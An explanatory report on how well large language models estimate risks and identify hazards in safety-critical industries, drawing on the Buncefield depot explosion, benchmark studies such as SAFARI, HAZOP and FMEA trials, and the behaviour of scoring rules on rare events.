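# Can large language models support risk management in high-stakes systems? The evidence on calibration and rare events

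## What does risk management need from an adviser?

Risk management is the practice of finding out what can go wrong in a system, judging how likely and how serious each failure would be, and deciding what to do about it. It matters most in high-stakes systems, such as chemical plants, aircraft, hospitals, power grids and banks, whose failure can kill people or cause very large losses. The nuclear and aerospace industries call the numerical form of this work probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts at a nuclear plant trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and assign a probability to each. Much of the input has always been expert judgement. Some organisations now also use large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text and underlie chatbots such as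 ChatGPT.

### The stages of the work, at one fuel depot

The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, shows what risk management involves and how it can fail. The fullest account of the causes is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the joint regulator for major accident hazards. Petrol began flowing into Tank 912 on the evening of Saturday 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning the tank's gauge stuck, so the control-room screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The tank overflowed from 05:37, and a vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across before exploding just after 06:01. By then more than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. The explosion, early on a Sunday, injured over 40 people and killed nobody. The Environment Agency's retrospective, *Buncefield* (2025), puts the cost at over £1 billion, the highest of any industrial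 accident in the UK.

Risk management starts with finding hazards, which are conditions or events that can lead to harm. Overfilling is an obvious hazard at a fuel depot, but far fewer people would have listed a missing padlock. Tank 912 had a backup switch, independent of the gauge, to close the valves if the level rose too high. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the maintenance contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and left it off. An adviser is useful at this stage if it raises less obvious hazards like this one. A poor suggestion takes up some of an engineer's time, whereas an omission can go unnoticed until the accident.

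The next stage is to estimate likelihood and consequence. After Buncefield, British fuel-storage operators did this with layers of protection analysis. The analyst takes the yearly frequency of events that could start an overfill and multiplies it by the probabilities that each protective layer fails, that the vapour ignites, that somebody is nearby, and so on. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) collected 15 of these studies. In one, the analyst assumed 0.95 starting events a year and three layers with failure probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.42. The other assumptions were a 0.5 chance that nobody would detect the overflow, a 0.4 chance of ignition, a 0.2 chance of a death, and certainty that someone would be in the area. The product is about 0.0019 a year, or 1 in 520.

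Across the 15 studies, the estimates ranged from roughly 1 in 500 a year to 1 in 50 million a year. Some of that spread reflects real differences between the sites. The lowest estimate came from a site that handled kerosene and ethanol, but even without that site the estimates differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Chambers and colleagues found that analysts often copied values from an industry standard without justifying them, and that only one study included a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with other inputs to see whether the conclusion holds. Many studies also failed to show that the layers were independent, although multiplying their separate failure probabilities is only valid if one layer's failure does not make another's more likely. At Buncefield, all three ordinary level alarms took their reading from the gauge that stuck, so counting them as three separate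 layers would have made the risk look far smaller than it was.

So a language model that supplies these numbers does not have to match a perfect human standard. The consequences were no easier to judge. The regulator concluded that the explosion was far more severe than anyone could reasonably have expected from what was known at the time. Such outcomes lie in the tail, the extreme end of a distribution, where losses are very large and past cases are few.

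Once it has estimates, the organisation chooses safeguards. For fuel depots, the official investigation board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* gave priority to keeping the liquid in the tank with high-integrity systems. Somebody then has to watch the system in operation. At Buncefield, a tank's gauge stuck and its displayed level stopped changing, but petrol kept flowing in for two and a half hours until the tank overflowed. The supervisors relied on alarms to know when to act, and the screen could fully show only one tank at a time. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. They needed something that would pick out one strange reading among many normal ones, without so many false alarms that they would stop paying attention.

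The last need is to learn from incidents, including harmless ones. The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times since 31 August. Staff often freed it by hand, the fault log did not show the pattern, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed. Much of this kind of evidence is in shift notes and call-out records, so reviewing it is an obvious task for a language model.

### Why the size of a small probability matters

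Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion, somewhat less than Buncefield did. Its expected cost, the probability multiplied by the loss, is $1 million a year if the probability is 1 in 1,000 a year, and $100,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. A safeguard that removes the risk entirely and costs $400,000 a year is therefore worth buying at the first probability but not at the second, and it breaks even at 1 in 2,500.

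In ordinary speech both probabilities are "very unlikely", and they differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An adviser that rounds to the nearest percent would report both as zero. Where data are lacking, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than exact figures. That is sensible, but in this example an error of one band reverses the decision.

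British practice leans towards safety, but it is just as sensitive to the estimated probability of an accident. Employers must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the example of a chemical plant with a 25-year life and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating the risk of those casualties is worth £9,283 over the life of the plant, at 2003 values. HSE multiplies this by up to about 10 to allow for disproportion, so the company might reasonably have to spend around £93,000. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, the same calculation would give about £930,000.

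Risk managers need to consider more than expected cost. A firm that loses $100,000 every year in minor spills and a firm with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected loss, but only the second could go bankrupt from a single accident. Regulators also set limits on risk that apply whatever the benefits. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives an upper limit for the risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. For a major industrial site, it proposes to treat an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE describes these figures as guidelines, to be applied with common sense. Still, the last figure falls between the two probabilities in the safeguard example, so if that accident could kill 50 people, an estimate of 1 in 1,000 would put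 the plant over the limit and an estimate of 1 in 10,000 would not.

### How a language model produces a probability

An LLM writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies and seven partner agencies, explains that developers usually build some randomness into the choice of token. The same question can therefore produce different answers.

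The probabilities a language model computes are probabilities of words. When it writes that a tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of overfilling, it generates that figure as text, like the rest of the answer. The figure may be a good estimate, since the training text includes accident statistics and engineering reports, but nothing in the way the model generates text guarantees that.

There are three main ways to get a probability out of a model:

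- **Ask for a number.** *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical prompt: after the model has answered a question, a second message asks for the probability that the answer is correct, as a number between 0 and 1 and nothing else.
- **Read the probabilities of the next words.** Here the model gets a statement to judge as true or false, and the researcher looks at the probabilities of those two words before the software picks one. Dividing the probability of "True" by the sum of the two gives the estimate. If "True" has 0.06 and "False" has 0.54, the result is 0.10. Another version, which *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes, multiplies together the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer.
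- **Sample many answers and count.** If 7 of 10 answers agree, the estimate is 70%. The smallest share above zero that 10 samples can show is 10%, so an estimate of 1 in 10,000 would take at least 10,000 samples. Even then the count measures how much the model's answers vary, which need not have anything to do with how often tanks overfill.

The three can disagree about the same question. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the token probabilities of an answer explained only 4.9% of the variation in the model's stated confidence. The wording of the request matters too. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) asked five models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. Rank correlations between the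 formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would mean that they ordered the questions identically. The stated number was 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. In about 27% of those, the model passed when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, although anyone more than two-thirds sure should answer under that rule. The five models were small ones from the Qwen2.5 family, and the questions were trivia and mathematics, so the results are weak evidence of how a leading model would assess an industrial risk. They are still a good reason to find out how someone obtained a model's probability before relying on it.

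### Calibration, discrimination and base rates

A good set of probabilities has two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that events given a 5% probability happen about 5% of the time. They discriminate well when events that happen get higher probabilities than events that don't. Both qualities are easiest to see by comparison with the base rate, which is how often a given kind of event happens, regardless of the evidence about a particular case.

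Take 100 tank gauges, of which 10 stick during a year. The base rate is 10%. Three advisers forecast which ones will stick.

| Adviser | Forecast | Gauges that stuck | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% for all 100 | 10 of 100 | Yes | No |
| B | 40% for 20 gauges, 2.5% for the other 80 | 8 of the 20, 2 of the 80 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 90% for the same 20, 50% for the other 80 | 8 of the 20, 2 of the 80 | No | Yes, as well as B |

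Adviser A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help inspectors decide which gauges to inspect. Adviser C points them to the right 20, but its percentages imply 58 failures where there were 10, and a manager who multiplied them by the cost of a failure would overspend badly. C is good enough for an organisation that only needs to rank its hazards by urgency, but deciding whether a $400,000 safeguard is worth buying requires accurate probabilities.

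One method tested on real models resembles Adviser A. Ghosh and colleagues compared ways of estimating confidence on 842 questions, of which the models had answered 28% correctly. After calibration, the models' stated confidence was off by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for agreement among 10 sampled answers. The error was smaller largely because stated confidence stayed close to the base rate. Agreement among samples was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it had a better Brier score, which rewards both this ability and calibration.

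### Advice, control and errors

In advisory use, the model informs a person, who decides and acts. For example, it might alert a supervisor that the gauge on Tank 912 has gone flat. In autonomous control, the model's output changes the system without a person approving each action, for example by closing the valve. Many arrangements fall between these two.

The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC places LLMs mostly in companies' business networks, away from the equipment. It advises that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, partly because they can make up plausible but false information. It allows for LLMs to support people's decisions, but warns that operators who rely on an AI system may miss whatever the system misses.

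An unreliable adviser can still be useful, but only if someone can detect or bound its errors. An engineer can check a suggested hazard by walking to the tank and looking for the padlock. Inspection can't confirm a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, and the depot would have to run for thousands of years to test it. The engineer can sometimes bound the error instead. If the safeguard cost $50,000 a year, it would be worth buying at either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, so an adviser that confused the two would not change the decision, but at $400,000 a year the decision would depend on which figure is right.

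## Can language models find hazards and rank them?

Safety engineers usually look for hazards by following a set procedure rather than by open brainstorming. They divide a system into parts and ask the same questions about each part. Researchers have tried language models on most of these procedures, and they usually conclude that the models are good at suggesting hazards and poor at ranking them. The evidence that models rank hazards poorly is stronger than the evidence that they suggest them well.

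### Four standard methods

The process industries mostly use the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to find hazards. Alhadiyah, of Petrochemical Industries Co. in Kuwait, says a HAZOP team typically has five or more people, including process engineers, operators and safety professionals. The team divides the process into sections, or nodes, and applies guide words to each one to ask how it could deviate from the design, according to Synergen OG's *AI in HAZOP*. "More", applied to the level in Tank 912 at Buncefield, would mean an overfill. The team would write down possible causes (a stuck gauge), consequences (a vapour cloud) and safeguards (the backup switch), then move to the next guide word.

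Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from components or process steps. The analyst lists the ways each one can fail, with causes and effects, and scores every failure for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10. A high detection score means the failure is hard to notice. In the procedure in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025), the analyst multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, which shows which failures to deal with first. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object that the scores only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but need not be twice as bad, so the product of the scores has no clear meaning. In their example, a failure with severity 3 and occurrence 8 gets the same number as one with severity 8 and occurrence 3, if both are equally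 hard to detect.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines commands because, according to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems start with components that each work as designed but interact unsafely. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of the system, then looks for unsafe control actions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four kinds. For example, a command to close a tank's inlet valve could be missing when the tank is full, could itself cause harm by sending a pressure surge back up the pipeline, could come too late, or could stop before the valve has fully closed.

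Carmakers use a hazard analysis and risk assessment under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers combine a malfunction with a driving situation and rate the result on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the situation arises. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means the driver or others involved could hardly avoid the harm.

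A lookup table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), in effect by adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D (the strictest level), 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, gives QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary quality procedures are enough.

### The SAFARI benchmark

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the automotive method. Their benchmark contains 3,000 cases from real vehicle projects, all involving the same malfunction, unintended drive force or torque. The cases differ in the manoeuvre, road layout, weather, visibility, speeds and other road users. Certified safety engineers wrote the original analyses in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case for the benchmark. They agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

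The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, two versions of DeepSeek V4, two of Qwen3.5, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7. Wu and colleagues ran each on 1,000 test cases with two kinds of prompt. Both contained the same three worked examples, but one also told the model to write out its causal reasoning before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

The first task was to describe the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk. Another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, compared each answer with the engineers' text and scored it from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues had certified engineers rate 180 of the outputs, and these ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.95 with Qwen's. Nine models were each tested with two prompts, and in 16 of these 18 tests they scored above 0.9 for naming the people at risk. The best score for describing the chain of causes leading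 to the event was 0.200.

The main fault was missing context. Models named the malfunction and the collision but left out the bend, the slippery surface or the poor visibility that made the situation dangerous. Part of the low score may be undeserved. In one example, the engineers' text describes the car going downhill and the model's describes it on a straight road, but the scenario printed in the paper doesn't mention a slope.

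In the second task, models rated exposure, severity and controllability, and the lookup table gave the safety level. Wu and colleagues scored the ratings by macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's picks that were correct and the share of the class's cases that the model found into one number between 0 and 1. Macro-F1 is the plain average across classes, so a rare dangerous class counts as much as a common harmless one. If 60 of 100 cases are QM, a model that always answers QM is right 60% of the time, but its macro-F1 over four classes is only 0.19.

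GPT-5.5 with worked examples only achieved the best macro-F1 for the safety level, 0.261. For comparison, Wu and colleagues wrote a few simple rules that used no language model.

| Rating | Best model, macro-F1 | Simple rules, macro-F1 | Model tests that the rules beat, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 |
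| Safety level | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 |

The very crude rule for controllability gave C2 if the car had no driver or the other road user was within a set safe distance, and C0 otherwise, so it could never give C1 or C3. It still did better than most of the model tests. Controllability errors matter because the rating feeds directly into the safety level. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing from 40 km/h. The engineers rated it E4, S3 and C1, which add up to 8, or ASIL B. The model gave the same exposure and severity ratings but rated controllability C3, which raises the total to 10, or ASIL D.

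That model was too cautious. Wrongly putting a hazard in QM is more dangerous, because a carmaker that accepted the answer would apply no special safety requirements to a function that its own engineers considered dangerous. This error became much more common when models had to write out their reasoning. Across the nine models, the share of ASIL A, B and C cases that they wrongly put in QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest level in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

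Overall accuracy can hide this problem. With written reasoning, the smaller Qwen3.5 model's accuracy on the safety level rose from 23.7% to 53.3%, the highest of any test. This is probably because QM is common in the data, so a model that chooses it more often gets more cases right while missing more of the dangerous ones. Some of the nine models also reason internally before they answer, so the experiment measures the effect of asking for a written explanation, not of reasoning itself. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a rating is more reliable because it comes with an explanation.

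SAFARI covers a single malfunction and has no ASIL D cases, so it can't show how models would perform on brakes, steering or the most serious hazards. It scores models against the engineers' judgement, so a model that correctly disagreed with them would lose marks. The models also worked from short descriptions with three examples each. Training them on the benchmark's other cases might improve the results, and OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.5. The figures measure how far mid-2026 models, used with little adaptation, agreed with automotive engineers.

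### HAZOP, fault trees and STPA

Studies of the other methods mostly used models that are now outdated, but the studies still show what kinds of error can occur and how to test a hazard analysis.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping and instrumentation diagram and a standard prompt, then compared the resulting worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert text, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid. A worksheet can evidently use the right vocabulary and still attribute a deviation to a cause that could not produce it. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. If 19% to 37% of those were valid, each worksheet had only about 7 to 13 valid scenarios.

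The safeguards were also heavily biased towards procedures. A procedure depends on somebody following it, and the Buncefield investigators had put equipment first.

*Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic* (Clegg, Habli and McDermid, 2024) tested GPT-4 on fault tree analysis, which depends on exact logic. A fault tree starts from one accident and works back through the failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and an OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough. The researchers gave GPT-4 short descriptions of four systems, including one that prevents tank overfills, and repeated the analysis 15 to 20 times for each system.

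One system supplied air to an aircraft cabin through two air-conditioning packs, both of which had to work. GPT-4 had described this requirement in its own analysis, but it consistently joined the pack failures with an AND gate, which means that the supply fails only if both packs fail. If each pack had a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year and the failures were independent, the correct OR gate would give about a 1 in 50 chance of losing the supply. The AND gate would give 1 in 10,000, which is about 200 times smaller.

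In the aircraft braking example, GPT-4 left out the emergency brake every time. Clegg and colleagues typically expected to make 5 to 10 attempts at correction before an analysis was good enough to finish by hand. Most users in their research group still preferred this to drawing the whole tree themselves, but they could correct the model's errors only because they knew the systems. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might well get these gates right. Clegg and colleagues' point about supervision would still apply when the analyst doesn't know the system.

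In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) asked ChatGPT and Gemini to carry out STPA and the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) on their own. FRAM examines how everyday variations in different parts of the work can combine to cause trouble. ChatGPT was generally more comprehensive, but neither model applied systems thinking or built on its answers to earlier prompts. Failing to build on earlier answers is a serious fault in STPA because each step depends on the last.

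*Safety analysis in the era of large language models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues) found that STPA-specific prompts helped, although ChatGPT's results were generally more conservative and less comprehensive. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced.

Results were more encouraging when a person worked interactively with the model. In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton worked through healthcare and aviation examples with ChatGPT and Google's Bard (now Gemini). They concluded that analysts could benefit, but called the findings exploratory. Developers have since moved toward keeping people involved. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of the field, describes tools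 that split the analysis into smaller tasks, such as extracting hazards and deriving requirements. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, from Fraunhofer IIS, describes a procedure in which engineers review each output before the model takes the next step.

### A comparison with working specialists

The most informative comparison with people who do this work comes from radiotherapy. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) examines the Radiation Planning Assistant, web software from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas that outlines the areas to treat or protect and plans the radiation dose. Two teams had already analysed the software without language models and listed 68 and 290 possible failures. The new study tested whether models could find any that those teams had missed.

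The participants were medical physicists, software developers and quality assurance engineers, all with at least three years' experience of the software. Each used one of four models: ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Phi-4-reasoning 14B or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The models produced 190 suggestions. The team discarded 44 as vague or irrelevant and another 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new failures. The specialists gave 3 of the 79 a risk priority number above 125, the high-risk threshold from an earlier study.

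All three were about responsibility. The highest-scoring was that users might skip the manual quality check because they assumed the software had already done it. Two groups of clinical users in South Africa found this plausible, though they said their own procedures made it unlikely. It is close to a failure on one of the earlier lists, "necessary physics QA not performed". Nair and colleagues count it as new because it comes from confusion over who is responsible, while the earlier failure comes from too much trust in the automated plan.

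The models also scored the failures, and the specialists then scored them again without reviewing the models' numbers.

| Average for the 79 failures | Models | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Risk priority number | 110 | 36 |

The models' average risk number was three times the specialists'. Some of that gap arose because the team kept the highest score when several models suggested the same failure. The scoring prompts also varied between participants. The models were closest to the specialists on occurrence, the score nearest to a probability, but averages over 79 failures can be close even if the individual scores are far apart.

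The averages also don't show that the models ranked the failures badly. A model can score everything too high and still get the order right, as Adviser C did in the tank-gauge example. But high scores would be a practical problem when a team applies a cut-off. If the average failure scores 110 and the cut-off is 125, a team that relied on the models' numbers would probably have far more than three high-risk failures to deal with.

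The study had no comparison group, so the same specialists might have found some of the 79 failures by meeting again without a model. Still, the suggestions did not appear in either of two detailed human analyses, and people who knew the software judged them usable. These findings are better evidence of practical value than similarity to a reference text.

Two papers for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium also involved engineers. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) compared models' safety analyses with those of experienced engineers. Seldon saw promise in using models to help with documentation and knowledge transfer, with human experts still in charge. In *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), system experts reviewed a HAZOP that a model had written for a portable water plant. This paper also advised caution in some areas.

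### Are models better at suggesting hazards than at ranking them?

An early source of this view is *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* by Collier, Gruss and Abrahams. In November 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 to analyse six consumer products: fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry erase boards and bath toys. They then surveyed product safety professionals about the results. ChatGPT generally did better at brainstorming failures and remedies than at other tasks, but the professionals found its guidance too generic and occasionally outlandish. The model is obsolete, but later work has reached similar conclusions. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, a 2025 review, reports that language models can suggest new failures but score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently. Wu and colleagues likewise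 consider current models better suited to exploring hazards than to assessing risk unaided.

Researchers judge the two tasks by different standards, which makes the comparison less fair than it looks. A suggestion usually passes if an expert finds it plausible and relevant, whereas a rating passes only if it matches a particular answer. Nair and colleagues could report a success after discarding 111 of 190 suggestions, but a set of severity ratings would not count as successful if the team had to discard more than half of them.

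Models do much worse when researchers judge their suggestions by a stricter standard. Most of the HAZOP scenarios that Lee and colleagues examined were invalid, and SAFARI's models scored at most 0.200 for the chain of causes. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* tests 19 models on laboratory hazards, using 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios. No model tested on hazard identification scored above 70%.

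Expert scores are also an imperfect standard for judging a model's ranking, because experts often disagree. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, where staff first scored 34 failures individually. For 17 of them, the scores for severity, occurrence or detection varied by more than 5 points on a ten-point scale. A model that disagrees with one specialist is therefore not necessarily wrong.

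Experts can sometimes agree on how to rank hazards even when they disagree on the numbers. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine et al., 2002) compared seven teams' analyses of the same ammonia storage plant. The teams that used probabilities gave very different frequencies for the same accidents but largely agreed on how to rank them. Teams that ranked hazards without probabilities could reach completely different conclusions. Such disagreement is a weaker explanation for the models' poor results in SAFARI, because its two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations before discussing them.

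The evidence supports using models to suggest hazards before using them to rank hazards, because a bad suggestion wastes only a little of an engineer's time. A bad rating looks just like a good one, and if it is too low, engineers may never consider the hazard again. The evidence doesn't establish that models are more accurate at suggesting hazards than at ranking them.

### Why a long list can still be incomplete

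Models can produce long lists quickly and at low cost. Liang and Sin, in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, generated about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes, and Lee and colleagues' cheapest worksheet cost about one cent. But a long list can still miss hazards. An expert can judge how many of the 200 rows are sensible, but counting the missing hazards would require a complete list, which nobody has. Siddique argues that nobody can confirm before a system is in use that an analysis has found every failure that could cause harm, since some are discovered only through incidents, often years later. Comparing the model's list with an expert's reveals the hazards that only the expert found, but not those that both missed.

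A more systematic tool can prevent some omissions. Tetteh and colleagues' STPA software creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. Runs with models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The slots keep a model from skipping the question of whether a valve could close too late. They don't help if the model left the valve, or a whole branch of the plant, out of its description of the system, because the software builds the slots from that description.

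Human workshops miss hazards too. Shebl and colleagues compared two hospital teams' analyses of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 9 were of types that neither team had listed. Seven of those 9 were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, though the teams had listed many subtler problems.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops on the same blood-thinning clinic, with five people in each and the same facilitators. One used a structured "what if" method and found 61 risks, while the other used a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72. Fewer than half of the risks on either list appeared on the other.

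That overlap allows a rough estimate of how many risks both workshops missed, using a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If two independent searches find 61 and 72 items, with 30 in common, the estimated total is 61 × 72 ÷ 30, or about 146. The true overlap was at most 30, and a smaller overlap would raise the estimate, so neither workshop would have found half of the risks. The method assumes that every risk is equally easy to find. In practice some are more obvious, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimated total too low.

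For the same reason, agreement among several models is not strong evidence that a list of hazards is complete. Models learn from much of the same published text, so they are likely to miss the same hazards, particularly those that depend on local details such as the missing padlock at Buncefield. More than a third of the suggestions in Nair and colleagues' study were duplicates. A team that took such overlap as a sign that few hazards remained would be too confident.

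The weakness of human workshops is thus a good reason to add a model's list, but not to replace the workshop with it. Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods and sources of data, because each finds risks that the others miss. A model can be one of those sources, and it will contribute most if the engineers write their own list first, since reading the model's list may narrow what they look for. The incident log should be another source, because at the two hospitals it recorded the omitted doses that both teams had overlooked and how often staff had reported them.

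## How can calibration on rare events be measured?

A single outcome can't show whether someone estimated a hazard's probability well. A tank probably won't overflow this year whether its chance of overflowing is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together. The usual scores work well for common events, but a forecaster can misjudge the probability of rare events by a factor of ten or more and still score well.

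### The standard scores

For an event that either happens or doesn't, let p be the forecast probability and y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared difference:

Brier score = (p − y)²

The Brier score rewards forecasts that are close to the outcome in absolute terms. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Lower is better, as for all the scores here.

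The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome:

Logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the event happens, or −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

The logarithmic scoring rule gives a forecast a better score the more probability it assigned to what happened, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the rule to people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

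Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, is not proper. For example, an adviser who gave every 1-in-10,000 accident a probability of zero would be 99.99% accurate.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares the average forecast in each bin (f) with the share of events that happened (o):

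ECE = sum over all bins of (n ÷ N) × |f − o|

Here n is the number of forecasts in the bin and N is the total. ECE measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, but it doesn't measure discrimination. It also doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out. In tests of language models, the "event" is often that the model's answer is correct.

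Risk managers also need forecasts of amounts, such as the size of a loss. Pinball loss scores a single quantile. If an adviser gives a 99% chance that the loss will be below q, then τ is 0.99, y is the actual loss, and

Pinball loss = τ × (y − q) if y is at least q, or (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

If an adviser says that losses will stay below q dollars with probability τ, the quantile score (also called pinball loss) can measure the quality of that forecast. On average, the score is best when losses stay below q as often as the adviser said they would. At τ = 0.99, it penalizes each dollar of loss above q 99 times as much as each dollar by which q was too high.

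The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges a whole distribution. F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, and I(y ≤ z) is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − I(y ≤ z))² dz

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. It rewards distributions that are both narrow and close to what happened.

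### How the scores treat small probabilities

Suppose an event's true probability is q and a forecaster says p. Over many cases, the forecaster's average Brier score is worse than that of one who says q by (p − q)². Under the logarithmic score, the difference is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

| True probability | Stated probability | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
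| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for forecasting 60% when the true probability is 50% is over 120 times the penalty for forecasting 1% when the true probability is 0.1%. Yet a tenfold error like the second was enough to reverse the decision about the $400,000 safeguard, while few decisions depend on the difference between 50% and 60%.

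The Brier score also treats the two middle rows alike. The logarithmic score penalises estimating a 1% danger at 0.1% about twice as much as estimating a 0.1% danger at 1%. But it can also penalise an overestimate more than an underestimate. When the true probability is 1%, an estimate of 10% receives five times the penalty of an estimate of 0.1%.

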